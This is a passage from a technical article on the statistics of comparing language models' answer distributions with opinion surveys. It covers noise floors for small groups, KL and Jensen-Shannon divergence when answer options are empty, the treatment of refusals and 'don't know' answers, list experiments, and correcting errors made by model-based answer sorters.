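This gives a true distance of √(0.094² − 0.031²) = 0.089, so noise accounts for only about 0.005 of the average score. The assumption is rough, because the effect of noise depends on where the model's errors lie.

The correction is much larger for small groups. The next table applies it to the scores of Llama 3 70B after training.

| Group | Noise floor | Measured distance | Estimated true distance |
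|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.012 | 0.084 | 0.083 |
| Black | 0.031 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| Hispanic | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Asian | 0.051 | 0.099 | 0.085 |
| No high school diploma | 0.043 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Jewish | 0.058 | 0.115 | 0.099 |
| Muslim | 0.089 | 0.144 | 0.113 |
| Hindu | 0.079 | 0.157 | 0.136 |

The measured distance between the model's predictions and survey opinions is noticeably larger for Asian Americans than for White Americans, but noise explains nearly all of this difference. Noise explains about half of the corresponding difference for Muslims and about a quarter for Hindus, so the model probably does predict these two groups' opinions less well than those of White Americans.

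A comparison with a much larger survey also found little difference by race. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared GPT-4o mini's stated distributions with a survey of about 60,000 people. It used only 20 groups, defined by ideology, gender and whether people were white, so that each group would have enough respondents. The average distance was 0.090. It was 0.001 lower for non-white people and 0.001 higher for women, and neither difference was statistically significant. It was 0.016 higher for very conservative people than for moderates. The comparison can't show whether the model is worse for particular minorities, because it puts all non-white people together.

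Noise mattered less for the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested in 2023, because those models' errors were so large. The distance between text-davinci-003 and various income groups was about 0.30. A floor of 0.058 adds only 0.006 to a distance that large, compared with 0.016 for the Jewish group in the table. Santurkar and colleagues named people over 65, widowed people and Mormons among the groups that all their models represented poorly. Noise can't explain the result for people over 65, whose floor is one of the lowest. It could have contributed slightly to the result for Mormons, who are only about 2 percent of American adults.

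### Measuring improvement

Suh and colleagues also checked whether training helped all groups equally. They calculated a "relative improvement", which is the reduction in distance from training divided by the gap between the original distance and the floor. For people without a high school diploma, training reduced Llama 2 7B's distance from 0.161 to 0.101. With a floor of 0.043, the relative improvement is 0.060 / 0.118, or 51 percent.

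This measure treats the floor as if it were simply added to the true distance. When noise adds in squares instead, the results change:

| Group | Noise floor | Before training | After training | Relative improvement | Improvement with noise in squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 and over | 0.013 | 0.195 | 0.115 | 44% | 41% |
| No high school diploma | 0.043 | 0.161 | 0.101 | 51% | 41% |
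| White | 0.012 | 0.176 | 0.097 | 48% | 45% |
| Muslim | 0.089 | 0.202 | 0.159 | 38% | 27% |

People without a diploma no longer appear to have an advantage over people aged 65 and over. Subtracting a high noise floor makes the remaining gap look small, which inflates the percentage for noisy groups.

On the original measure, gains ranged from 38 to 54 percent across the 22 groups used in training, and Suh and colleagues concluded that they were balanced. After accounting for noise using squared distances, the range is about 27 to 49 percent, and Muslims and Hindus gained the least. Survey noise can therefore make small groups look worse represented than they are and make their improvement look larger than it is.

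### Intervals and equal samples

The easiest remedy is to compute a bootstrap interval for each group's score. The researcher draws new samples of people, as in the procedure above, but compares each one with the model instead of the original survey. The intervals show which differences between groups are too small to trust, though they don't remove the noise.

The average of these bootstrapped distances shouldn't replace the original score. Each new sample adds noise to what is already in the survey, so for a perfect match the average would be about 1.4 times the floor. The increase over the original score is an estimate of the bias, and subtracting it from that score is a common correction. For a perfect match, this removes only about 40 percent of the floor.

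A researcher can also compare groups fairly by drawing a sample of the same size from each. The noise is then similar for every group if their weights and spread of answers are similar. If the model still looks worse for Muslims when every group has 18 respondents, its errors are probably larger for Muslims. However, this method discards most of the data from the large groups.

Merging answers or groups reduces the number of nearly empty categories. Pew Research Center's *Looking to the Future, Public Sees an America in Decline* (2019) combines "very bad" with "somewhat bad" in its breakdown of opinions on interracial marriage, which gives 7 percent for Democrats and 16 percent for Republicans. But merging hides how many people hold the most extreme view.

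More respondents would solve the problem directly. Pew Research Center recruited larger samples of Hispanic, Black and Asian adults in 2019, 2022 and 2023. But larger samples are expensive, and they don't help with the older waves in OpinionQA.

### Pooling across groups

Multilevel regression with poststratification estimates a small group's opinions partly from those of similar people in other groups. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate the share of a small religious group that would answer C or D in the running example. The survey includes 25 members of the group. Three of the 15 members under fifty gave one of these answers, as did 5 of the 10 older members. The raw estimate is 8 out of 25, or 32 percent.

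1. **Regression.** The researcher uses all the respondents in the survey to predict the answer from traits such as age, education and region. Suppose this predicts 18 percent for the younger members of the group and 32 percent for the older ones.
2. **Partial pooling.** The estimate for each age group is a weighted average of its own data and the prediction. Its own data get a weight of τ² / (τ² + p(1 − p)/n), where p is the predicted share, n is the number of respondents and τ is how far groups typically differ from their predictions. The researcher estimates τ from the whole survey. If it is 5 points, the weights are 0.20 and 0.10, and the estimates become 18.4 and 33.9 percent.
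3. **Poststratification.** The researcher weights the estimates by the true size of each age group. If 70 percent of the group's members are under fifty, the result is 0.7 × 18.4 + 0.3 × 33.9, or about 23 percent.

The raw estimate has a standard error of about 9 points. The pooled estimate has an error of about 3.5 points, if the regression is right on average and τ is correct. Repeating the calculation for the other two running totals gives the whole distribution.

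But the method moves the estimate towards the opinions of people outside the group. If half of all older members would answer C or D, as half did in the sample, 33.9 percent is far too low. The method works worst for groups whose opinions differ most from what their other traits predict, and these are often the groups researchers most want to study. It can also distort the comparison with a language model, because a model that fails to reproduce what is distinctive about a group will score too well against an estimate that has lost some of the same distinctiveness.

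### Combining people's answers with predictions

A language model can also help to estimate the human distribution. Deng, Zollo and colleagues (2025), in *QuEst*, combine a small number of human answers with a large number of predictions. The model predicts the answers of the people in the survey, as well as those of many others from the same population. In its simplest form, for an average or a running total, the estimate is

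human average + λ × (prediction for everyone else − prediction for the people surveyed)

The difference in brackets shows whether the survey happened to reach unusual people. If the model predicts that these respondents are more tolerant than the rest of the population, the formula adjusts for it. If the model is wrong by the same amount about everyone, the error cancels. The factor λ, which the method calculates from the data, is close to zero if the predictions are uninformative.

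Deng and colleagues tested the method on OpinionQA with 100 to 1,000 human answers and 2,000 predictions from Llama 3.1 70B. They estimated the average of the middle half of opinions, not W1. Combining human answers with predictions gave the lowest error when there were few human answers. With about 1,000 human answers, using them alone did as well. Using predictions alone did markedly worse.

The gain depends on how well the model predicts individuals' answers. For an average, the method multiplies the variance by 1 − r²/(1 + n/N), where r is the correlation between predicted and real answers, n is the number of people surveyed and N is the number of extra predictions. With 100 people, 2,000 predictions and a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is as precise as a survey of 131 people. With a correlation of 0.3, that falls to 109. For a group of 25, even a correlation of 0.5 adds the equivalent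 of eight people, and the theory behind the method assumes large samples.

Researchers can also correct the model instead of the survey. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* fits a regression that converts a model's answer shares into survey shares, then applies it to new questions. As few as one to ten survey distributions were enough to fit a useful correction. With larger training sets, the average score of five models rose from 81 to 86 out of 100 when the models stated the distribution, and from 64 to 85 when the shares came from five sampled answers. Some of the larger gain probably comes from smoothing out the noise in those five answers. But the correction made the match worse for some groups, and a researcher would need enough respondents from each group to tell which.

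## KL divergence when an option has no answers

Unlike total variation and the Wasserstein distance, which are finite for any sample, KL divergence is infinite whenever people choose an answer that the model's generations don't include. With few generations, this often happens even when the model's answer probabilities match people's exactly. Researchers usually avoid it by adding a small constant to each count, but the constant can then determine the score.

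*Measuring the Machine* (2026), which compares models with national surveys, uses KL divergence as its main measure because it rises sharply when a model almost never gives an answer that a significant minority of people choose.

### When only the survey is a sample

Suppose a researcher reads the model's shares from its token probabilities, so that only the human shares contain sampling noise. Suppose also that the model matches the population exactly. Write p̂ for the shares among n respondents. When the sampling errors are small,

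KL(p̂‖p) ≈ ½ Σ (p̂ᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

The average squared error in a share is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n, so each answer adds (1 − pᵢ)/(2n). Since the shares add up to 1, the total for k options is

Floor ≈ (k − 1) / (2n)

In the four-option running example, this is 0.05 with 30 respondents and 0.003 with 500. The imperfect model's true KL is 0.018, so 30 respondents are far too few to measure it and 500 are probably enough.

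The floor for KL divergence doesn't depend on how opinion is spread over the options, unlike the floor for total variation. Each option adds a similar amount, even if few people choose it. D, for example, accounts for about a third of the floor, though only 3 percent of people choose it.

*Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy* (2020) reports that, for a perfect match, n times the KL approaches a gamma distribution with an average of (k − 1)/2 as the sample grows, which gives the same floor. *Sharp Concentration Inequalities for the Centered Relative Entropy* (2021) relates KL to a standard test of whether a sample comes from a given distribution. By that test, with 500 respondents, a perfect match in the example would score above 0.008 only one time in twenty.

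This bias is easier to correct than the bias in total variation. The measured KL between the survey and any model q is

KL(p̂‖q) = Σ p̂ᵢ ln p̂ᵢ − Σ p̂ᵢ ln qᵢ

The second sum is correct on average because sampling errors in p̂ cancel out. All the bias comes from the first sum, which doesn't involve the model, so sampling adds the same average amount to every model's score on a question. A researcher can subtract this amount. The example model would score about 0.021 with 500 respondents and about 0.08 with 25, and the subtraction brings both scores close to 0.018. The correction matters most when comparing groups of different sizes. For a weighted survey, n should be the effective sample size.

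### When the generations miss an answer

None of this helps if the model's shares also come from a sample. If people choose D 3 percent of the time and the model's sample share is zero, the KL term is 0.03 × ln(0.03/0), which is infinite. A model that gives D exactly as often as people do has a 0.97³⁰, or 40 percent, chance of never giving it in thirty generations. The example's imperfect model, which gives D 1 percent of the time, has a 74 percent chance.

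An empty cell is an answer option with a count of zero. Getting the risk of one below 5 percent takes 99 generations for the perfect model and 299 for the imperfect one. Even then, the average KL is infinite, because there is always some chance of an empty cell.

The reverse case is harmless. If nobody in the survey chose D, its term is zero by convention, whatever the model's share.

The usual fix is to add a constant c to each of the model's counts before calculating its shares. If none of the thirty generations chooses D, its estimated share becomes c/(30 + 4c). The next table shows how much D then adds to the KL, along with the two models' average scores over many batches of thirty generations. It treats the human shares as exact.

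| Constant added | D's term if D never appears | Perfect match (true KL 0) | Example model (true KL 0.018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.041 | 0.035 |
| ½ | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.085 | 0.124 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Adding 1 makes the imperfect model look better than the perfect one. A batch without any D answers gets an estimated share of 1/34, or 2.9 percent, which happens to be very close to the human share of 3 percent. But adding 1 also raises the estimate in batches that include D. The estimated share of D averages 5.6 percent for the perfect model and 3.8 percent for the imperfect one, so the imperfect model appears closer to the human share.

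Adding one half produces a tie. The smaller constants rank the models correctly, but the scores mostly reflect how often D happened to be missing. With 10⁻⁹, the perfect model scores about 0.63 on average when D is missing and about 0.05 when it isn't.

### A published score that depends on the constant

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the smallest of these constants in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*. They simulated 100 people from Understanding Society, a British survey that questions the same people every year. Their method, LifeMem, gives each simulated person a memory of events that a real respondent reported. They compared it with several simpler methods, including one that gave the model only the question.

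After 10⁻⁹ was added to every count, the KL divergence from the people's answers to the simulated ones was between 15.4 and 16.0 for the question-only method and between 2.0 and 3.5 for LifeMem, across three language models.

The models always picked their most likely answer, so the question-only method gave all 100 simulated people the same answer. With 100 answers, each percentage point of real people who chose a different option adds about 0.25 to the KL, because ln(100/10⁻⁹) is about 25. In the running example, a model that always answered A would have a KL of 14.0 with the constant 10⁻⁹, but 2.0 if the researcher added one half to the model's counts instead.

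LifeMem is probably better than the question-only method. Wang and colleagues also used entropy to compare how evenly the answers were spread, and a constant that small hardly changes entropy. With Llama 3.1 8B, the entropy gap between people and the model was 0.37 for LifeMem and 0.71 for the question-only method. But the KL scores exaggerate the size of the improvement, and they aren't comparable with scores from studies that use other constants.

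Studies also differ in where they add the constant and which logarithm they use. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles that models state with the ones they follow in specific situations, adds 0.001 to the shares in the denominator rather than to the counts, and uses base-10 logarithms. With this method, an answer with a 3 percent share in the numerator and none in the denominator would add 0.044 to the divergence, or 0.10 in natural logarithms.

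### What the theory says

A better formula can't remove the problem entirely. Bu and colleagues prove that every method of estimating KL from samples has an unlimited worst-case error, no matter how many samples it uses, even with only two options.

Suppose half of all people answer yes to a question. One model outputs yes once in a million generations, and another once in a billion. A thousand generations from either model will almost certainly contain no yes, so the samples look the same. But the KL divergence is 6.2 for the first model and 9.7 for the second, and it grows without limit as yes answers become rarer.

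An estimate is possible if there is a limit, f, on how many times more often people give any answer than the model does. In the running example, the largest ratio is 3, for answer D. Bu and colleagues analyse what they call the augmented plug-in estimate, which adds a constant to the model's counts as in the table above. With k options, m people and n generations, its worst-case squared error is of the order of

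(k/m + kf/n)² + (ln f)²/m + f/n

The squared bracket is the bias, and the other terms are the variance. The limit f multiplies k/n, so keeping the bias low takes many more model generations than survey respondents if the model might give some answer only a tenth as often as people do. The result requires at least 10kf generations, which is 120 for four options and f = 3.

A researcher doesn't know f. After thirty generations without a D, they can't tell whether the model gives D a third as often as people do or a thousandth as often. Assuming a limit on the ratio therefore means assuming part of the divergence they are trying to estimate.

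*Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions* (Han, Jiao and Weissman, 2016) also shows that no method works without such a limit. It studies a simpler fix that replaces a share of zero with 1/n. In the running example, this raises D's share from zero to 3.3 percent, slightly more than the human share, so D's term becomes negative.

They then construct a method whose worst-case error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It uses the plug-in formula with a bias correction where a share is clearly above zero. Near zero, where the logarithm changes steeply, it replaces the logarithm with a polynomial that can be estimated without bias. With n samples, this method performs about as well as the simpler fix with n ln n samples. Bu and colleagues found a similar improvement.

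The result applies to problems where the number of options is large and grows with the sample, such as comparing how often two authors use each word in the dictionary. It also leaves out constant factors. For thirty samples, n ln n is about 100, and the constants could easily outweigh a gain of that size. Han and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of options, the ordinary plug-in estimate is already as accurate as possible once the samples are large enough.

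A survey question with four or five options and thirty generations has too few options for the first result to apply and too few generations for the second. More generations, or token probabilities where they are available, will help more than a better estimator. If neither is possible, a researcher can at least report the score with two constants and say how many options were empty.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence

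The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids infinity without a constant. It compares both distributions with their average, r = (p + q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖r) + ½ KL(q‖r)

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. Any answer that people give has a nonzero share in that average, so the denominator is never zero. If 3 percent of people choose an answer that the model never gives, that answer adds ½ × 0.03 × ln 2, or about 0.01, to the divergence. The largest possible divergence is ln 2, about 0.69, which occurs when the two distributions have no answers in common.

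Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) used it in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* to compare models' answers with an American election survey. They tested whether rewording the prompts makes models favour socially acceptable answers less. They simulated 5,441 respondents per question, so the sampling noise is tiny.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is still biased when there are few generations. For small differences, it is about a quarter of KL, and its noise floor (the average score of a perfect match) is lower than KL's by a similar factor. In the running example, a perfect match scores about 0.014 on average with thirty generations, more than three times the imperfect model's true divergence of 0.004.

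Options missing from the samples make two distributions look further apart than they are. Liu, Pillutla and colleagues studied this bias for Jensen-Shannon and related measures in *Divergence Frontiers for Generative Models* (2021). They recommend adding one half to each count as a rule of thumb, but this helps most when the number of options is close to the number of samples. Their experiments with images and text used between 128 and 2,048 categories.

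Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite because of its low sensitivity, which also makes it easy to overlook an opinion the model never gives. A model that never answered D but otherwise matched people as closely as possible would have a divergence of 0.011. Some studies subtract the divergence from 1 to get a similarity score, which would be 0.99 for this model.

*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that when models predicted how people would answer a security survey, their answers looked similar to people's by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but most models did much worse by a score based on the chi-square divergence. The chi-square divergence divides squared differences by the expected shares.

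JSD can also stand for either the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is the square root of the divergence. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) uses the distance for answers that have no natural order. A divergence of 0.004 is a distance of about 0.06, so the same model can look very close or noticeably wrong depending on which one a paper reports.

### Training with exact probabilities

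KL causes fewer problems as a training loss than as a score for counted answers, provided it is taken from the survey shares to the model's token probabilities. Suh and colleagues used this direction to train models on SubPOP. A language model gives every possible token a probability above zero, so the loss stays finite. An answer that nobody in a group chose adds nothing to the loss.

Sampling noise in the survey still raises the loss, by about 0.06 for a group of 25 and a question with four options, but on average the increase is the same for every model.

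Suh and colleagues chose this direction because it heavily penalises a model for giving a low probability to an answer that many people choose. They also tried Wasserstein distance as the loss. Both losses led to similar Wasserstein distances on questions held out from training, but training on Wasserstein distance led to a higher KL. They suggest that KL mainly penalises very low probabilities, without changing the overall shape of the distribution much.

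Training on whole distributions also avoids the empty cells that rounding can create. Turning each distribution into, say, 50 individual answers in proportion to the shares would round an answer that fewer than 1 percent of people choose to zero. Suh and colleagues tested this approach with Llama 2 7B and got an average distance of 0.110 on OpinionQA, compared with 0.106 for training on the exact shares.

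KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the model to the survey, can again be infinite. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2025) uses this direction for its training loss. The survey shares are in the denominator, and the model always gives every answer some probability, so the loss is infinite if even one answer was chosen by no respondents.

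Options with no answers are very common in the data, which group respondents by five or six background questions. One of the simulated questions asks about satisfaction with the government on a scale from 0 to 10, so any group of ten or fewer people must leave at least one of the eleven options empty. An implementation therefore has to skip the empty options or add a constant to the survey shares. If the constant is very small, the loss heavily penalises the model for giving an answer that happened to be missing from the sample.

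## Refusals, "don't know" and options that were never offered

An option can go unchosen by chance, and a larger sample will usually include someone who picks it. Other answers are missing for reasons that more data won't fix. People may refuse a question or say they don't know. A model may write something that fits none of the options, or give probability to an option that the model provider's interface doesn't report. The questionnaire also leaves out some views.

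Researchers usually discard missing responses and rescale the other shares to add up to 100 percent. This hardly affects the estimated shares of common opinions, but the discarded share is often larger than the harmful tail.

### What OpinionQA leaves out

OpinionQA's questions usually end with the option "Refused". Santurkar and colleagues leave it out of both distributions because the Wasserstein distance (W1) needs every option to have a place on the scale, and "Refused" has none. They compare refusal rates separately.

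People refused 1.5 percent of the time. The nine models' refusal rates ranged from 1.75 percent for OpenAI's text-davinci-001 to 21.2 percent for j1-grande, a model from AI21 Labs. The four models without human-feedback training had rates of 13 to 21 percent. A model that picked at random among four answers and "Refused" would have a rate of 20 percent, so the high rates probably don't mean that the models were reluctant to answer.

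Santurkar and colleagues keep hedging answers such as "neither" or "about the same" and place them in the middle of the scale. If "very good" is 1 and "very bad" is 2, "neither good nor bad" is 1.5. This makes sense for people who hold a middle position, but less so for those with no opinion. For example, the answers to a question about whether a white person may darken their skin for a Halloween costume run from "always acceptable" to "never acceptable", followed by "not sure". By the same rule, "not sure" would fall halfway between "sometimes" and "rarely".

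Hedges also affect the score's range. The published formula divides W1 by the number of options minus one, which is 2 for a question with positions 1, 1.5 and 2, even though the largest possible distance on that question is 1. If the calculation follows the formula, a model that always gives the opposite answer to everyone else scores 0.5 instead of 0.

Some token probabilities were unavailable because OpenAI's interface returned at most 100 of them and AI21's at most 10. If an option wasn't among them, Santurkar and colleagues used an upper bound on its probability, which was either the lowest probability on the list or all the probability left over, whichever was smaller.

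This upper bound can be far too high for a rare answer. Suppose the ten reported tokens add up to 97 percent and the least likely of them has 0.4 percent. Answer D in the running example is then assigned 0.4 percent, even if its real probability is 0.01 percent. The difference barely changes total variation (TV), but if 3 percent of people choose D, its KL term is 0.06 with the upper bound and 0.17 with the real value, so the model looks closer to people than it is.

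The largest omission is the probability that goes to tokens other than the listed options. The options together received at least 30 percent on average, depending on the model, which Santurkar and colleagues consider reasonable. But at 30 percent, a rescaled probability of 1 percent for option D corresponds to a raw probability of only 0.3 percent. The other 70 percent went to tokens that could have begun any kind of answer. The rescaled distribution therefore describes only what the model does when it replies with a letter.

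The settings for generating answers can also remove an option. Chapala and colleagues sampled from two Llama models with top-p set to 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches 90 percent and discards the rest. The model in the running example gives A, B and C a total of 99 percent, so with this setting it would never generate D, no matter how many answers the researcher collected.

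### "Don't know" as an ordinary answer

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, which has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. Some questions include "don't know" or "DK/Refused" as a lettered option like any other, while others have no such option. The paper uses the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores the order of the answers, so "don't know" doesn't need a position among them.

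But this makes the score depend on how often people say "don't know". Suppose a model matches a country perfectly, except that it never says "don't know" and 10 percent of people do. With natural logarithms, the distance is 0.19. It falls to 0.08 if only 2 percent of people say it, and to 0 if the question doesn't offer the option. Countries where people often say "don't know" can therefore look badly represented even if the model is right about every opinion.

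The prompt also discourages refusals by ending partway through a reply that names the option the model would pick if it had to. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, the model gave "depends on the situation" 67.3 percent and "morally unacceptable" 0.8 percent. About 31 percent of Americans chose "morally unacceptable". The model's written answer was also "depends on the situation", followed by a statement that, as an AI system, it doesn't make moral judgments. The dataset records this answer as an opinion, though it is close to a refusal.

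Chapala and colleagues drop a respondent's "don't know" answers and refusals but keep their answers to other questions, so people and models have the same options. They leave an abstain option for models to future work. Grief-Albert and colleagues also drop people's refusals and rescale the remaining answers.

Treating refusal as an option is simple with TV but not with W1. Suppose 5 percent of people refuse the question in the running example, the others answer as before, and the imperfect model never refuses.

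| Treatment of refusals | TV | W1 | W1 divided by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.050 | 0.120 | 0.040 |
| Extra option before A | 0.088 | 0.126 | 0.032 |
| Extra option between B and C | 0.088 | 0.151 | 0.050 |
| Extra option after D | 0.088 | 0.276 | 0.069 |

TV rises by about four points wherever the refusal option is placed, and it can never be lower than the difference between the two refusal rates. W1 more than doubles if refusal comes after D, because moving a refusal to A then counts as four steps. Placing refusal before A lengthens the scale but adds little distance, so dividing W1 by its maximum gives the model a better score than dropping the refusals would.

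A researcher could instead make refusal equally far from every answer, for example 1.5 steps. That avoids treating it as a moderate or extreme opinion, but the number of steps is still arbitrary. Reporting W1 and the refusal rates separately, as Santurkar and colleagues do, avoids having to choose a distance.

Dropping a model's refusals can be misleading when the answer is harmful. If a chatbot declines to answer 90 percent of the time and picks D in 3 percent of the remaining cases, its users see D only 0.3 percent of the time. Rescaling to exclude the refusals makes it appear to express the prejudice as often as people do.

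### What rescaling assumes

When a person refuses, there may be an opinion behind the refusal. Let r be the share of people who refuse, h the share of the others who choose D, and g the share of refusers who would have chosen D. The true share is

(1 − r)h + r·g

Dropping the refusals and rescaling the remaining answers gives h, which is correct only if g equals h, that is, if the people who refused would have answered like everyone else.

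Without this assumption, g could be anything from 0 to 1. If 5 percent refuse and 3 percent of the rest choose D, the true share is between 0.95 × 3 = 2.85 percent and 2.85 + 5 = 7.85 percent. The gap between these worst-case bounds always equals the refusal rate. At OpinionQA's average refusal rate of 1.5 percent, the range is 2.95 to 4.5 percent.

A larger survey doesn't narrow the bounds. With 2,500 respondents, the 3 percent has a sampling margin of error of about 0.7 points, much less than the five points of uncertainty from refusals.

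The imperfect model's TV of 0.05 could be anywhere from 0.038, if all the refusers would have chosen A, to 0.088, if they would all have chosen D. Its W1 of 0.12 could be between 0.076 and 0.226. The model picks D 1 percent of the time, so people could choose D from nearly three to nearly eight times as often as the model.

The extremes are unlikely, and a researcher can also calculate the result under a milder assumption. For example, if refusers were five times as likely as others to choose D, D's true share would be 3.6 percent. But choosing such an assumption requires some idea of why people refuse.

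Similar bounds apply when a model gives invalid answers. In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, S P and colleagues (2026) showed models pairs of sentences about religious groups, one more stereotyped than the other, and asked which was more socially acceptable. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the stereotyped sentence about 16 percent of the time and the other about 68 percent of the time. In each language, 15 to 19 of its 105 answers were invalid. Dropping these would raise the stereotyped share to 19 percent, while counting none or all of them as stereotyped gives bounds of 16 and 32 percent. GPT-4o mini gave no invalid answers and chose the stereotyped sentence about 8 percent of the time, so it did better even if none of Gemini's invalid answers are counted as stereotyped.

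### Do people hide prejudice?

People might refuse a question because they expect others to disapprove of their answer. They might also replace their true answer with a more acceptable one, which researchers call social desirability bias. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledge that the Pew panel behind OpinionQA has had this bias.

Tufts University's *Silent Identities* describes a 1992 American election survey in which more than a third of respondents said "don't know" when asked about government efforts to integrate schools. The remaining answers were overwhelmingly supportive, but there is evidence that many of those who said "don't know" opposed integration. Methods that adjust for such missing opinions also predicted the racially charged 1989 New York mayoral election better than the raw polls did.

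With a third of the answers missing, worst-case bounds are almost useless. If 3 percent of those who answered chose D, its true share among all respondents could be anything from 2 to 35 percent.

"Don't know" answers do seem largely to reflect how uncertain people are about an issue, though. *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) examined 161 questions from 11 surveys. The percentage of people who said "don't know" explained about half the variation across questions in the other respondents' average confidence. But a pattern across many questions doesn't rule out that people hide their views on a few sensitive ones.

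Leaving out the "don't know" option may not help either. Elkjær and Wlezien, in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, argue that people with little information may then answer more randomly. In the running example, if 5 percent of people picked one of the four answers at random, D's share would rise from 3 to 4.1 percent.

Dropping these answers can also change whose opinions the estimate reflects. Across hundreds of American surveys, poorer people were more likely to say "don't know" when asked to name the country's most important problem.

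A list experiment tries to measure opinions that people won't admit to. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, a guide from a network of political researchers, also calls it the item count technique. It works as follows:

1. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups.
2. One group sees a list of harmless statements. The other sees the same list with a sensitive statement added.
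3. Respondents report only how many statements apply to them, not which ones.
4. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated share of people to whom the sensitive statement applies.

In a textbook example, respondents counted how many things on a list would upset them. The average was 0.42 higher when the list included a black family moving in next door, which implies that 42 percent of respondents would be upset by this. The method has its own errors, because some people give a plausible number without counting and others still doubt that their answer is anonymous.

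Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, combined 30 years of list experiments and found that the bias in direct questions was typically less than 10 percentage points and close to zero on some topics. This is evidence that surveys don't usually miss large amounts of hidden prejudice. But a bias that is small relative to a common opinion can be large relative to a rare one. If 3 percent of people said they agreed with D and another 5 percent secretly agreed, its true share would be 8 percent.

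List experiments are also too noisy to settle the matter for an answer like D. If the number of statements people report has a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 2,524 respondents, the size of the smallest poll in OpinionQA, would have a standard error of about 4 points. With the same number of respondents, a direct question that 3 percent of people agree with has a standard error of about 0.3 points. A list experiment would need about 40,000 respondents to reduce its standard error to 1 point.

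The bias can run in either direction. Some Republicans may be reluctant to admit that they don't believe Donald Trump's claims of electoral fraud, while Democrats who do believe them may hide it. Insincere respondents can also inflate a rare answer. So a researcher can't infer from the refusal rate how far D's share is from the truth. Even the worst-case bounds can fail, because they assume that everyone who answered was honest.

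### When a model sorts the answers

Grief-Albert and colleagues used a language model to assign free-text answers to options or mark them as unusable. It agreed with a human expert on 74 percent of 200 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the 146 answers that both assigned to an option, agreement was 81 percent and kappa was 0.72. These figures imply about 52 disagreements. In about 28 of them, the model and the expert chose different options, and in the other 24 they disagreed about whether the answer was usable.

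Even with a much better sorter, misclassified answers can outnumber genuine ones in a rare category. Suppose a sorter correctly recognises 98 percent of D answers but also puts 2 percent of all other answers in D.

| True share of D | Share sorted as D | Wrongly sorted, as a percentage of those |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 67% |
| 3% | 4.9% | 40% |

The imperfect model gives answer D 1 percent of the time but appears to match people's 3 percent. A model that really matched people would appear more prejudiced than they are.

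There are many more answers outside D than in it, so the errors don't cancel. The problem gets worse as the category gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of content that makes up 0.1 percent of a platform.

If a sorter catches 90 percent of it and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of everything else, the measured share is almost double the true one, according to the paper.

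The standard correction uses two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of true D answers that the sorter puts in D, and specificity is the share of other answers that it keeps out of D. The measured share is then

measured = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true share gives the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

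For the imperfect model, this is (0.0296 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.96, which is 0.01, the correct share.

Estimating the error rates from a hand-sorted sample of answers adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. By its formula, specificity matters far more than sensitivity when a category is rare. If a researcher hand-sorts 200 answers that aren't D, the uncertainty in specificity alone gives the corrected share a standard error of about 1 point, as large as the imperfect model's whole share of D. Halving that standard error takes about 830 such answers.

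*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) concludes that 48 hand-checked answers per system were too few for a precise corrected result. It also shows that if each system's share could be off by five points, only one of the three differences between systems would be certain to keep its direction.

The correction also fails if the sorter is too weak. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the formula divides by a number close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result is then unstable. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated checker that missed most of the faults in conversations with customer-service-style agents and reported none in one set. Without human labels, a result of zero from such a checker puts no useful limit on the true rate.

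The hand-sorted answers must also resemble the ones the researcher wants to correct. D can be more common in the hand-sorted set, because the formula uses separate error rates for D and for other answers. But if the sorter misclassifies one model's sarcastic answers more often than another's, error rates measured on one model won't apply to the other.

With four options, the researcher needs the rate at which the sorter confuses each option with every other one. Grief-Albert and colleagues' 81 percent agreement gives a rough idea of how large the errors are. If the expert was always right and the sorter's errors were spread evenly over the other three options, a true share of 3 percent would appear as about 8.6 percent. Most errors probably fall on neighbouring options, which would affect D less and add less to W1.

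### Views that nobody listed

Pew often begins with open-ended questions and uses the replies to decide which options to offer. A view that hardly anyone mentions at that stage is unlikely to become an option.

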